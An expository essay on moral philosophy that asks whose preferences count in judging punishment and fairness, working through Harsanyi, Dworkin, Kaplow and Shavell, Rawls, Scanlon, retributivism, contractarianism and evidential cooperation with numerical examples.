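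½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(Abby only) + ½W(Ben only)

If we set W(neither) at 0, the social utility of giving both children a treat is the utility of giving one to only the first child plus the utility of giving one to only the second.

The assumptions rule out a separate concern for fairness. Diamond, who wanted society to value fair lotteries, rejected the second assumption. Someone who thinks it better for the children to share the same fate must reject the third, because the children themselves don't mind which toss takes place.

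The theorem doesn't show that the weights are equal. A ranking that gives Abby a weight of 5 and Ben a weight of 1 meets all three assumptions. Equal weights require a further assumption of impartiality and a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different doubt. As Greaves (2017) describes it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of the utilities that represent people's choices between gambles, but not that those utilities measure well-being. Suppose two people are cautious, and the utility that represents their choices between gambles is the square root of their well-being. The first policy gives them well-being of 100 and 0, and the second gives them 36 each. The square roots add up to 10 under the first policy and 12 under the second, so Harsanyi's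 sum is higher under the second. Total well-being is 100 under the first and 72 under the second, so a utilitarian who adds up well-being would choose the first.

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi treats willingness to take risks as evidence of how much something matters to a person. If a man risks his life to escape a government that has barred him from university, he evidently wants an education very much. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" has no precise numerical meaning of its own. If so, the cautious people's "square root of well-being" may not refer to anything definite.

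Even if Greaves is right, the theorem doesn't distinguish good preferences from bad ones. U₁ reflects all of the first person's preferences, including those about what happens to other people. The bystander's wish to see the divider fined is therefore part of the sum unless someone excludes it.

### Ten thousand onlookers

Suppose a penalty lowers an offender's utility by 100 units, deters nobody, and raises the utility of each of N onlookers by 0.01 because they enjoy seeing him punished. Its total effect is 0.01N − 100, which is positive once there are more than 10,000 onlookers. With a million onlookers, the net gain is 9,900. If their pleasure is what counts, the same calculation applies to punishing an innocent man, as long as the onlookers think he is guilty.

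Some onlookers may dislike the spectacle. If one in ten feels 0.05 units of distress instead of 0.01 of pleasure, every ten onlookers add a net 0.04 units, and the penalty increases total utility only if there are more than 25,000 onlookers. The distress raises the threshold, but a large enough crowd can still meet it unless the distress outweighs the others' pleasure.

Bentham regarded even malicious pleasure as good in itself, but he held that no penalty should be created just to produce it, because the pleasure never equals the offender's pain. This is plausible for one offender and one victim, but much less so with a large audience, because the offender suffers the same pain however many people enjoy it. The total pleasure could stay below the offender's pain only if each onlooker's pleasure shrank as the audience grew, and someone who reads about the punishment in a newspaper has no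 obvious reason to enjoy the story less because others have read it.

Hare, another utilitarian, dismissed such cases as fantastic. He thought our moral intuitions suit everyday life and may mislead us in bizarre situations. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that nobody in the example needs fantastically strong feelings, because a large enough majority with weak feelings can outweigh a small minority. Prejudice could also change the outcome of ordinary decisions about segregation or immigration. Hare added that governments do better to discourage cruel pleasures than to satisfy them. Chang objects that persecution would then be wrong only if people could learn to stop enjoying it.

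Giving vindictive pleasure less weight doesn't solve the problem either. If it counts at a hundredth of its full weight, it takes a million onlookers instead of 10,000 to justify the penalty. As Chang points out, only a weight of zero solves the problem for audiences of every size.

Harsanyi preferred to apply the utilitarian test to general rules, because people plan their lives around the rules they expect others to follow. A rule that let courts punish people to please an audience would make everyone less secure, and that fear might outweigh the pleasure. But this too depends on how large each effect is. If the public felt sure that only a despised minority would suffer, the rule could still pass the test.

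### Leaving out malice

Harsanyi's own solution was to leave out antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of ill will. For Harsanyi, someone with malicious wishes remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". Only his malice is excluded, so his hunger, for example, still counts as much as anyone else's.

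This can change whether the bystander's own choice counts as a gain for her. Suppose she has the Fehr–Schmidt function with a = 1 and b = 0.6, so she spends 25 points on punishing a divider who keeps everything, which raises her utility from 10 to 17.5. If her dislike of being behind (measured by a) is envy and we remove it, the same choice lowers her utility from 35 to 17.5. Harsanyi's total then counts the choice as a loss for her, even though she is better off by her own preferences.

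A wish for retribution is harder to classify. The bystander may resent the divider, and resentment is on Harsanyi's list. Or she may bear him no ill will and believe that people who break rules should be punished. We can't tell from the experiments on secret punishment which of these the punishers felt. Harsanyi offered no formal test. He mentioned that the philosopher Leonard Nelson wanted morality to respect only legitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for them. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward.

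### Leaving out every preference about other people

Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people should have. He thought utilitarians should count only personal ones. The onlookers' preference is external whether they are malicious or principled, because it concerns what happens to somebody else. Their 0.01 units therefore don't count, and the penalty has a total of −100. Dworkin's rule still allows utilitarians to punish people. If the penalty also prevented thefts that would have reduced their victims' utility by 150, it would have a total of +50, since not wanting to be robbed is a personal preference.

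Dworkin's main example is a law school that admits only white students. Suppose a place is worth 10 to either a black or a white candidate, and forty white residents would each gain 0.1 if the white candidate got it. Admitting the white candidate then gives a total of 14, against 10 for the black candidate, who loses because other people think less of him. Dworkin called this a form of double counting that denies the black candidate equal concern and respect.

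H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that nothing is counted twice, because each resident's wish enters the sum once, as each candidate's does. Leaving out the residents' wishes would undercount the residents, who could then complain of unequal treatment themselves. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what Dworkin needs to prove. Dworkin later explained that he meant the phrase as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

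Dworkin's fuller argument is about political preferences. Suppose a Nazi wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarianism gives everyone's preferences equal weight, so a utilitarian must regard the Nazi's view as false, and Dworkin thinks she can't consistently help put it into effect. Chang doubts that this would be a contradiction, because one can think a view false and still count the satisfaction it gives. But the utilitarian would then have to make some people worse off to please others who hold a theory she rejects, and her policies would depend on how popular that theory was.

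Robert Goodin described such exclusions as "laundering preferences". He argued that if we add up preferences because each person matters, we already have a reason to disregard a wish that some people should matter less. This is a better defence than the charge of double counting, but it justifies fewer exclusions than Dworkin wanted. It justifies excluding the Nazi's wish and perhaps the sadist's, but not obviously that of an onlooker who respects the offender as an equal and thinks that anyone who did the same, including herself, should suffer the same penalty.

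### Does altruism go too?

A wish for other people to do well is also an external preference, so Dworkin excludes it. Harsanyi at first counted altruistic preferences, including the extra concern people have for family and friends, but in 1988 he accepted Dworkin's wider exclusion.

There is a utilitarian reason to leave altruism out of the sum, which is that counting it favors people with many friends. Suppose that a benefit of 3 could go to an insider or an outsider, and that ten members of the group each value an insider's gains at 0.5 per unit and an outsider's at 0.2. If we count their altruism, helping the insider is worth 3 + 15 = 18, while helping the outsider is worth 3 + 6 = 9. If we leave it out, helping either one is worth 3.

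Counting altruism when adding up utilities doesn't change the ranking of options if the altruism favours nobody in particular. If everyone in a population of n gives every other person's own interests the same positive weight w, counting this concern multiplies every option's total by the same positive factor, 1 + (n − 1)w.

Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences is fair to outsiders only when their own interests are already in the sum. If a government adds up only its citizens' utilities, foreigners affect the total only through citizens who care about them. Excluding external preferences removes that concern, so foreigners' interests no longer affect the total.

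Excluding such preferences can also go too far in people's private lives. Dworkin would exclude even a preference for consuming less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a government would then have a reason to discourage environmentalists from recycling, since their effort would count against it and their moral satisfaction would be ignored. He proposes counting people's moral preferences about how they themselves live, but not about how others should live. This rule would count a villager's wish to have nothing to do with a cheat, but not her wish that he suffer.

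### A taste for justice

By contrast, the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell define well-being in *Fairness Versus Welfare* (2003) as everything that matters to a person, including satisfaction at knowing that vicious criminals get what they deserve. They count this taste just like a taste for art or wine, however strong or weak it actually is. They think policy analysts should not decide what other people should value.

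They give no weight to fairness itself. In their view, there is no reason to impose a fitting punishment that satisfies nobody and prevents nothing. They searched the literature on retribution from Aristotle onwards for such a reason and found mostly metaphors, such as restoring a moral balance. They also argue that insisting on the deserved penalty for murder can lead to more murders if a different penalty would deter more people.

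Kaplow and Shavell use social norms to explain why fairness appeals to people. People learn, or are born with, a readiness to keep promises and hold wrongdoers to account, because these habits usually make life better for everyone. The habits then seem valuable in themselves, even to people who design laws. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that fairness has no value of its own, since people probably acquired their concern for each other's welfare in much the same way.

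With 20,000 onlookers, a simple sum under this view gives the penalty a total of +100. Kaplow and Shavell still count the onlookers' pleasure, but they don't insist on a simple sum, since they allow the distribution of well-being to matter too. They also expect that other people's distress will usually outweigh a sadist's pleasure, and that laws that frustrate cruel tastes may gradually change them.

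### A penny for everyone

Kaplow and Shavell also tried to prove that giving fairness any weight of its own has an unacceptable result. Their argument is meant to cover even theories that let other goods outweigh fairness. Thomas Scanlon, for example, in an essay reprinted in *Rights* (Nino 1992), treats fair procedures as valuable even apart from any benefit to particular people, but accepts that other goods can sometimes matter more.

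Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, give the formal proof. The Pareto principle in the title holds that if everyone is better off under one policy than another, the first is better. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, set out the reasoning in plain steps, which we can apply to punishment:

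1. Imagine two legal systems under which every person is equally well off. In the fair one, punishments fit the crimes. In the unfair one they don't, but people have other benefits that make up for it, including for any displeasure at the injustice.
2. If fairness has weight of its own, the fair system is better.
3. Now suppose the unfair system becomes slightly cheaper to run, and everyone in it receives an extra penny. If fairness has more than a negligible weight, the fair system is still better.
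4. But everyone is better off in the unfair system with the extra penny. The principle of fairness therefore recommends a system that is worse for every single person.

A simpler version assumes that everyone is in the same position, for instance equally likely to commit an offence and to suffer from one. Any policy then changes everyone's well-being by the same amount, so whenever fairness and well-being favour different policies, choosing the fair one makes everybody worse off. Kaplow and Shavell admit that people are rarely in the same position, but they think the result matters because the Golden Rule and similar tests of impartiality require us to judge principles as if we were.

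### Fairness that people can waive

Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, accepts that the formal proof is valid but rejects two of its assumptions. One is continuity, which here means that a tiny gain in some good can't outweigh a large unfairness. The other is independence, which here means that the ranking of two policies doesn't depend on whether a third is available. (Both differ from the expected-utility axioms of the same names.)

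Chang proposes that people have a right to the fairest available policy but can waive it. If everyone prefers the extra penny, they waive the right and take the money. If even one person objects, the fairest policy stands. Kaplow and Shavell reply that a penny each, or a billionth of a cent, would then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that this happens only when nobody wants to insist on fairness.

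Their other objection is that such a theory contradicts itself. An example with two people shows the difficulty.

| Policy | Fairness | First person's well-being | Second person's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fair | 5 | 5 |
| B | Somewhat unfair | 7 | 4 |
| C | Very unfair | 6 | 6 |

Compared in pairs, A beats B and B beats C on fairness, because in each pair one person would object whether the less fair policy was rejected or adopted. But C beats A because both people prefer it, so the ranking is circular.

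If rights can be waived, the choice of policy depends on which policies are available. When all three are possible, both people are entitled to A and both waive it in favour of C. When A is impossible, they are entitled to B, and the first person won't give up 7 under B for 6 under C, so B is chosen. Removing A therefore changes the choice from C to B, the same kind of menu dependence shown by the guest who leaves the last apple. Kaplow and Shavell consider this absurd, but it is less so if people are exercising rights, because what someone will accept in exchange for a right depends on what the right entitles her to. But no fixed social utility function over the three policies can represent these choices.

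Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) raised a further objection in a comment on the 2001 article. They accept the result for a single society with one fixed set of individual utility functions. But welfarism, the view that only utilities matter, usually also requires every society to combine utilities in the same way, whatever its people want. The proof doesn't establish this without further assumptions. For instance, one society might give more weight to the worst-off than another does because its rich people enjoy cruelty. Each society's ranking would depend only on utilities and respect the Pareto principle, but the two rankings would differ for a reason other than utility.

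Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that this is correct but irrelevant to their purpose. They argued that people who want the punishment to fit the crime want fairness to affect decisions within their own society, and would not be satisfied if it affected only how societies differ. This is a good defense of the proof, but it doesn't show that a society must count every pleasure at full weight. The Pareto principle applies only where everyone prefers the same policy, and the offender doesn't prefer to lose 100 units.

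Excluding malice can still conflict with the principle. Suppose two enemies are considering exchanging insults. Each would lose 1 from the insult he receives and gain 2 from the other's hurt, so both want to go ahead. If the malicious pleasure isn't counted, the total is −2 and the exchange is wrong. Under Chang's proposal, each enemy has a right not to be insulted and can waive it, whereas the man whose punishment would entertain 20,000 people has not waived any right.

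## How do anti-utilitarian views decide whose values count?

A utilitarian can protect the man whose punishment would entertain 20,000 people only by leaving some of their wishes out of the sum. Philosophers who reject adding up people's wishes avoid that problem, but they still have to decide who can object to a rule and on what grounds.

"Anti-utilitarian" can describe either ethical views on which adding up people's utilities doesn't settle what is right, or a movement in French social science that denies that self-interest explains social life. In *From the Social Sciences to One Social Science* (2018), the movement's founder, the sociologist Alain Caillé, applies "utilitarian" to any doctrine based only on what is useful, whether to individuals pursuing their own gains or to a community seeking the greatest happiness. His definition covers both selfishness and utilitarian ethics, which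 differ because a utilitarian may have to give away most of what she owns.

### Gifts, honour and interest

Caillé's group, founded in 1982, has the acronym MAUSS, after the anthropologist Marcel Mauss. In his *Essay on the Gift*, published in the 1920s, Mauss argued that people everywhere recognise three linked obligations: to give, to accept and to give in return. At a potlatch, a festival of the Kwakiutl in North America, rival chiefs tried to outdo each other by giving away furs and other valuables, and sometimes by destroying goods. A chief who could not match his rival was humiliated.

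According to Vandenberghe's *Marcel Mauss, MAUSS and Maussology* (2024), Caillé thinks a gift combines interest with generosity and obligation with freedom. This view conflicts with the assumption that people are selfish, but not with expected utility theory, since a chief who prefers honour to furs can have a utility function. However, the function would not show whether he gave out of friendship or to humiliate his guest.

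In *The Gift as Sufficient Source of Normativity*, Caillé (2002) tries to base an ethics on these obligations. On this account, outsiders gain standing when people include them in the exchange. Gifts first turned enemies into allies, and the universalist religions later taught people to give beyond their own circle. Punishment is also part of the practice, since anyone who refused a gift or failed to return it risked war.

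The economist and philosopher Christian Arnsperger objected that such an ethics would approve of anything that binds people together, even a Nazi festival. Caillé holds that the morality of the gift ranks freedom above obligation and openness to others above closing oneself off. This ranking would rule out the festival, but many actual practices of giving don't follow it, so the ranking needs its own defence. The groups Mauss described gave each other women and children as well as food and shells. We can't infer from the obligation to give whether those women's wishes counted.

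### Rawls and the separateness of persons

The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores what he called the separateness of persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes the fault as lumping everyone together, so that benefits to some can justify violating the rights of others. A person who endures a dentist's drill gets the healthy tooth herself, but when onlookers enjoy an offender's punishment, no one experiences both the pain and the pleasure.

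Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know who they will turn out to be. The answer depends on how they choose. Suppose again that a penalty costs the offender 100 units, deters nobody and gives each of 20,000 onlookers 0.01. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to be any of the 20,001 people expects to gain

(20,000 × 0.01 − 100)/20,001 ≈ 0.005

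and accepts the penalty. Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to argue for maximising average utility. Rawls denied that people behind the veil should rely on such probabilities and thought they would protect themselves against the worst position. That position is −100 with the penalty and 0 without it, so they refuse. They would accept a penalty that prevented attacks costing each victim 1,000, because the worst position would then be worse without it.

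Rawls also held that people who enjoy seeing others have less freedom have no claim to that enjoyment, because they would have agreed beforehand to principles that rule it out. A bystander's pleasure in someone's punishment would presumably count only if those principles allowed it.

If a utilitarian objects that Rawls ignores the onlookers' welfare, Rawls can reply that their large total benefit is only a sum of small gains. No person receives more than 0.01 units, and none of the total compensates the offender.

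Rawls is less generous to outsiders. He designed his principles of justice for a single society, and later gave societies a duty to help poorer ones only until those societies could run their own affairs justly. Stark points out in *Contractarianism and cooperation* that Rawls also accepted David Hume's idea that justice applies only among people of roughly equal ability. This seems to exclude people who depend on others, such as some disabled people, even though Rawls wanted to base claims to justice on personhood.

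### What could each person reasonably reject?

T. M. Scanlon doesn't use a veil of ignorance. In his view, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People may object only to how living under the principle would affect them personally, and they must also consider everyone else's objections. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person can't reject a principle for burdening her if every alternative would burden someone else more.

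In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon compared individuals' objections one at a time. In his example, a technician is in great pain in a television station's transmitter room, and the station can help him only by interrupting a match that a huge audience is watching. No single viewer's objection is nearly as strong as his, so the station must help him, however many people are watching. But the same method could not easily explain why a rescuer should save five strangers instead of one, since all six have equally strong objections to being left to die.

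Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, gives up the one-at-a-time comparison. Suppose X is stranded on one rock, and Y and Z on another, and a principle would let the rescuer save X. Scanlon's new argument runs as follows:

1. Y has a reason to reject the principle, which is that she would die.
2. X has an equally strong reason to want the principle.
3. If Y rejects it, Z lives too, and Z's reason to be saved counterbalances X's.
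4. Nothing is then left to set against Y's own reason, so she can reasonably reject the principle. Z can reject it in the same way.

Once numbers matter, the problem of the viewers returns. Scanlon answers that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and that a stranger's momentary enjoyment isn't relevant when someone else is in great pain. The same answer would exclude the 20,000 onlookers. Harsanyi excluded certain kinds of preference, such as malice, from every decision, whereas Scanlon excludes even an innocent pleasure, but only from some decisions. The station should still consider its viewers when it schedules maintenance, for example. Scanlon has no general account of relevance and admits that what counts as relevant is a moral question, so his theory explains less than it first seems to.

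A law against theft passes Scanlon's test easily because everyone has a strong reason to want security, and people can avoid the penalty by not stealing. Secret punishment that protects nobody is much harder to justify to the person who suffers it. In his 1998 book, Scanlon also rejects the idea that wrongdoers' suffering is good in itself, so the bystander's wish to see an offender lose money would not justify the fine.

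Scanlon's test covers all rational beings, wherever they live, and nobody can veto duties to outsiders out of contempt for them. He contrasts this with Gerald Gaus's view that a moral rule must be acceptable to each person given that person's own values. A single citizen who thinks the needy don't deserve help could then block a duty to help them.

Giving everyone's needs this much weight could make morality very demanding. In an example from Derek Parfit, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years but lengthen White's by many more. Scanlon replies that a principle requiring such gifts would be worth less to White than it appears, because White would have to give up the organ as soon as someone else needed it more. A stranger pulled out of a pond doesn't have to give up the benefit in this way, so the duty to rescue remains.

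Animals can't accept or reject principles. The lecture notes *Contractualism on animals* conclude that real people looking for rules that no one could reasonably reject would not agree to give animals basic rights. Scanlon thinks it can still be wrong to ignore an animal's suffering, but for reasons outside his theory, which he doesn't explain.

He would answer the charge of ignoring welfare by saying that his test requires considering every person's objection, including the ones that lose. Someone whose objection loses can be told that her reasons were taken as seriously as anyone else's, while a utilitarian can tell her only that other people gained more.

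### Desert

Immanuel Kant held that a court may punish a person only because he has committed a crime, and never merely as a means to some benefit for him or for society. On this view, called retributivism, punishment is justified because the offender deserves it. The onlookers' pleasure and the victim's anger are irrelevant, so punishing an innocent man is unjustified no matter how many people it would please.

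Retributivism gives less support to third-party punishment than its name suggests. Kant reserved punishment for courts, condemned private revenge, and limited punishment to violations of people's rights. The divider who keeps the 100 points that the experimenters gave him is ungenerous, but he has taken nothing that belonged to the recipient, so a Kantian court would not punish him. Retributivism also protects outsiders equally, because a thief deserves the same penalty whether he robs a neighbour or a foreigner. The Papua New Guinean bystanders who punished mainly on behalf of their own clan were not following this principle.

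The utilitarian charge is most damaging where punishment helps nobody. Kant imagined an island society about to disband and insisted that it first execute the last murderer in its prison. Many later retributivists avoid this conclusion by holding that a court may punish only the guilty, and no more than they deserve, but may let them off if punishing them would do no good. These retributivists can reply that they care about everyone's welfare and refuse only to pursue it by using a person as a tool.

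### Duties to one's own

Some philosophers, called partialists, think that relationships create special duties. Communitarians such as Michael Sandel argue that people owe loyalty to families and nations they never chose to join. Many respondents in the survey on universalism thought it morally right to give more to a compatriot than to a foreigner, and partialists offer a justification for this view.

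A partialist can say that a woman has a special duty to stand up for her cousin when someone cheats him. It doesn't follow that she may ignore a cheated stranger, let alone that a judge may go easy on a relative. Most partialists hold that outsiders keep their basic rights and that relationships add duties without removing any.

Elmore (2021), in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, appeals to relationships to argue that morality covers animals. People plainly owe something to the animals they live with, and Elmore infers that we have general duties to animals because they are the kinds of beings with whom we can have relationships. This makes the capacity for a relationship matter, as well as the relationship itself. Foreigners have that capacity too, so the argument supports including outsiders more than it supports favouring one's own group.

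The best reply to the charge that partiality neglects outsiders' welfare is that friendship and family life make up a large part of anyone's welfare and could not exist if people gave everyone equal concern. This explains why some partiality is good for people in general, but it offers little to a poor person whose friends and relatives are all just as poor.

### Those who can benefit each other

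Contractarians, who follow Thomas Hobbes, base morality on self-interest. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that moral rules are the terms on which self-interested people would agree to cooperate. Only those who can offer each other something have standing. Suppose two farmers both gain by agreeing not to rob each other. If they extend the agreement to a neighbour who is too ill to work or steal, they give up the chance to take his goods and get nothing back. By the same reasoning, a foreigner has standing if he trades with the farmers but not if he is destitute. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality of this kind.

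Contractarians value punishment because it makes following the rules in people's interest. The economist Ken Binmore regards a society's moral rules as an equilibrium of the repeated game its members play, and fairness as a device that evolved for selecting among equilibria. He thinks a bystander's taste for punishment matters because it helps sustain an equilibrium.

Binmore's work also contains a partial answer to the objection that contractarians abandon the powerless. In one of his examples, only a mother and her daughter are alive at any time. The daughter bakes two loaves, then has a daughter of her own and grows too old to bake. Everyone would rather eat one loaf in youth and one in old age than two in youth. Suppose each daughter feeds her mother if and only if the mother followed the same rule when she was young. Even a selfish daughter then gives up a loaf, because otherwise her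 own daughter will let her starve. The rule protects the old women, who are helpless, but it would not protect someone who had never been able to bake.

Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that contractarianism is more inclusive than its critics, and even Gauthier, have suggested. In Cohen's view, it can justify equal standing for human persons in some respects, and enough standing for many animals to require decent treatment, although some beings may have more standing than others. Contractarians can also appeal to sympathy. If one of the farmers loves the sick neighbour, protecting him is part of what she wants from the agreement. But he would lose that protection if she stopped caring about him.

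The strongest contractarian reply is that the theory covers only what even a selfish person has reason to accept. The agreement leaves kinder people free to do more.

### Cooperating with people who think alike

Mutual gain can also lead back to a sum of utilities. Douglas Hofstadter described a game for 20 people who think alike and can't communicate. Each can either give 2 dollars to every other player or take 5 dollars for herself. If all of them take, each gets 5 dollars, and if all give, each gets 38. Taking always pays a player 5 dollars more, whatever the others do. But if the players think so similarly that one player's choice is evidence of the others' choices, her expected payoff may be higher if she gives. It is higher if each of the others is at least 14 percentage points more likely to give when she gives than when she takes, since 0.14 × 38 is just over 5. Hofstadter called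 this reasoning superrationality. Many decision theorists reject it, because her choice doesn't cause anyone else's.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) applies the idea to civilisations so far apart that they can never interact. He proposes that everyone who reasons this way should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with the weights set impartially so that each gains equally from the compromise.

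Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that cooperators must all use the same weights to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone worse off. This is because different weights leave trades undone. Suppose one civilisation values a unit of art as much as a unit of prevented suffering, and another values it half as much. At the margin, the second could give up one unit of prevented suffering for two of art, while the first gave up 1.5 units of art for 1.5 of prevented suffering. Together they would gain half a unit of each.

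Choosing the weights is harder. Treutlein objects that putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and adding them up can leave some cooperators worse off than if they had never cooperated. The next table uses invented numbers to show how.

| Policy | First civilisation | Second civilisation | Plain sum | Sum with triple weight on the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own values | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
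| Even compromise | 14 | 14 | 28 | **56** |
| Lopsided compromise | 8 | 30 | **38** | 54 |

The plain sum is highest for the lopsided compromise, under which the first civilisation loses 2. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of gains among those that leave nobody worse off. Here that is the even compromise, with a product of 4 × 4 = 16. A weighted sum can produce the same result, but only if someone has found suitable weights.

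This proposal counts the values of some people whom contractarians leave out. Oesterheld argues that we should help cooperators who can never help us, because those who could help us apply the same reasoning to their own position. But beings who can't reason like this, such as animals, count only if cooperators care about them. Oesterheld could reply to the charge that he ignores these beings' welfare by saying that many cooperators probably do care about them.

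A cooperator's wish for retribution would count in the sum like any other value unless someone excluded it. Oesterheld asks whether only moral preferences should count and how far to correct them for bias, but a wish to see justice done may be a moral preference that survives correction. He also thinks superrationality has few implications for how people on Earth treat each other, because they usually have better evidence than their own choices of what others will do.

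### Whose norms?

Anyone who wants to respect a culture's values could look for them in its norms, but those norms may mainly reflect the values of the people who enforce them. Krupka and Weber's ratings can't show whether they do, because raters are paid for matching other raters' answers. A rater who thinks a rule is unjust but expects others to approve of it still earns more by reporting approval.

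Wylie and Gantman (2024), in *Cooperation, domination*, argue that third-party punishment of official, written rules helps people to cooperate but also helps powerful groups to dominate others. In Virginia's slave codes of 1705, the rules themselves were oppressive. Rules that look fair can have the same effect if people enforce them selectively. In the United States, a neighbourhood's racial composition predicts arrest rates for minor offences such as playing loud music. People who favour social hierarchy are also more likely to want the police to intervene when a Black American, rather than a white one, breaks a rarely enforced rule such as a parking restriction.

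Official rules also make punishment easy. A New Yorker who calls the city's complaint line about graffiti gives up almost nothing, and the police do the rest, so even a slight dislike of the offender is enough to motivate the call. We therefore can't infer from frequent punishment that the punishers care much about the rule.

Unequal enforcement doesn't prove that a rule exists to dominate people. For example, a noise rule can protect residents everywhere and still lead to unfair arrests. Wylie and Gantman don't measure how much punishment serves each purpose, and they conclude that neither purpose comes before the other.

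Utilitarians have a good answer to this problem. Suppose a rule makes 60 people each gain 1 unit of utility and 40 others each lose 2. Most people may rate the rule as appropriate, but the total is 60 − 80 = −20 because utilitarians also count the people it harms. If 90 people gained instead of 60, however, the total would be 90 − 80 = 10, and utilitarians would approve of the rule.

Scanlon's test protects the 40 in both cases, as long as their loss is serious and the others' gain is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a person could reject a racist principle even if a random one would impose the same burdens, because the racist principle also denies her respect. Contractarians have more difficulty protecting the 40, because a group that can control another by force may gain little from an agreement with it.

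### What could these views maximise?

Philosophers can rewrite many moral theories as rankings of outcomes, and most of these views have a natural candidate for something to maximise.

| View | What it could maximise | What that would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Equal liberties first, then the position of the worst-off | That people would agree to this |
| Scanlon, 1998 | The reverse of the strongest objection | How many people object |
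| Retributivism | The number of people treated as they deserve | The ban on punishing one innocent person to convict ten guilty ones |
| Special duties | A separate weighted sum for each person | That the relationship is the reason for the weight |
| Contractarianism | The product of the parties' gains | Anyone who can't offer a gain |
| The ethics of the gift | The strength of social ties | The giver's freedom |

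A retributivist could repair the formula by ranking each person's own punishment of an innocent as worse than any number of wrongful punishments by others. The formula would then forbid the acts the retributivist wants forbidden, but it would treat the innocent person's claim not to be punished as a fact about how the punisher ranks outcomes.

Scanlon's newer view is harder to put into a formula, because a viewer's enjoyment counts when the station schedules maintenance but not when the technician is in pain. A function could assign the enjoyment a different value in each decision, but someone would first have to decide which reasons are relevant. Even when adding up values and applying Scanlon's test lead to the same choice, he thinks the reasons differ. A utilitarian saves Y and Z because two lives are better than one, while Scanlon saves them because each could reasonably object to being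 left on the rock.
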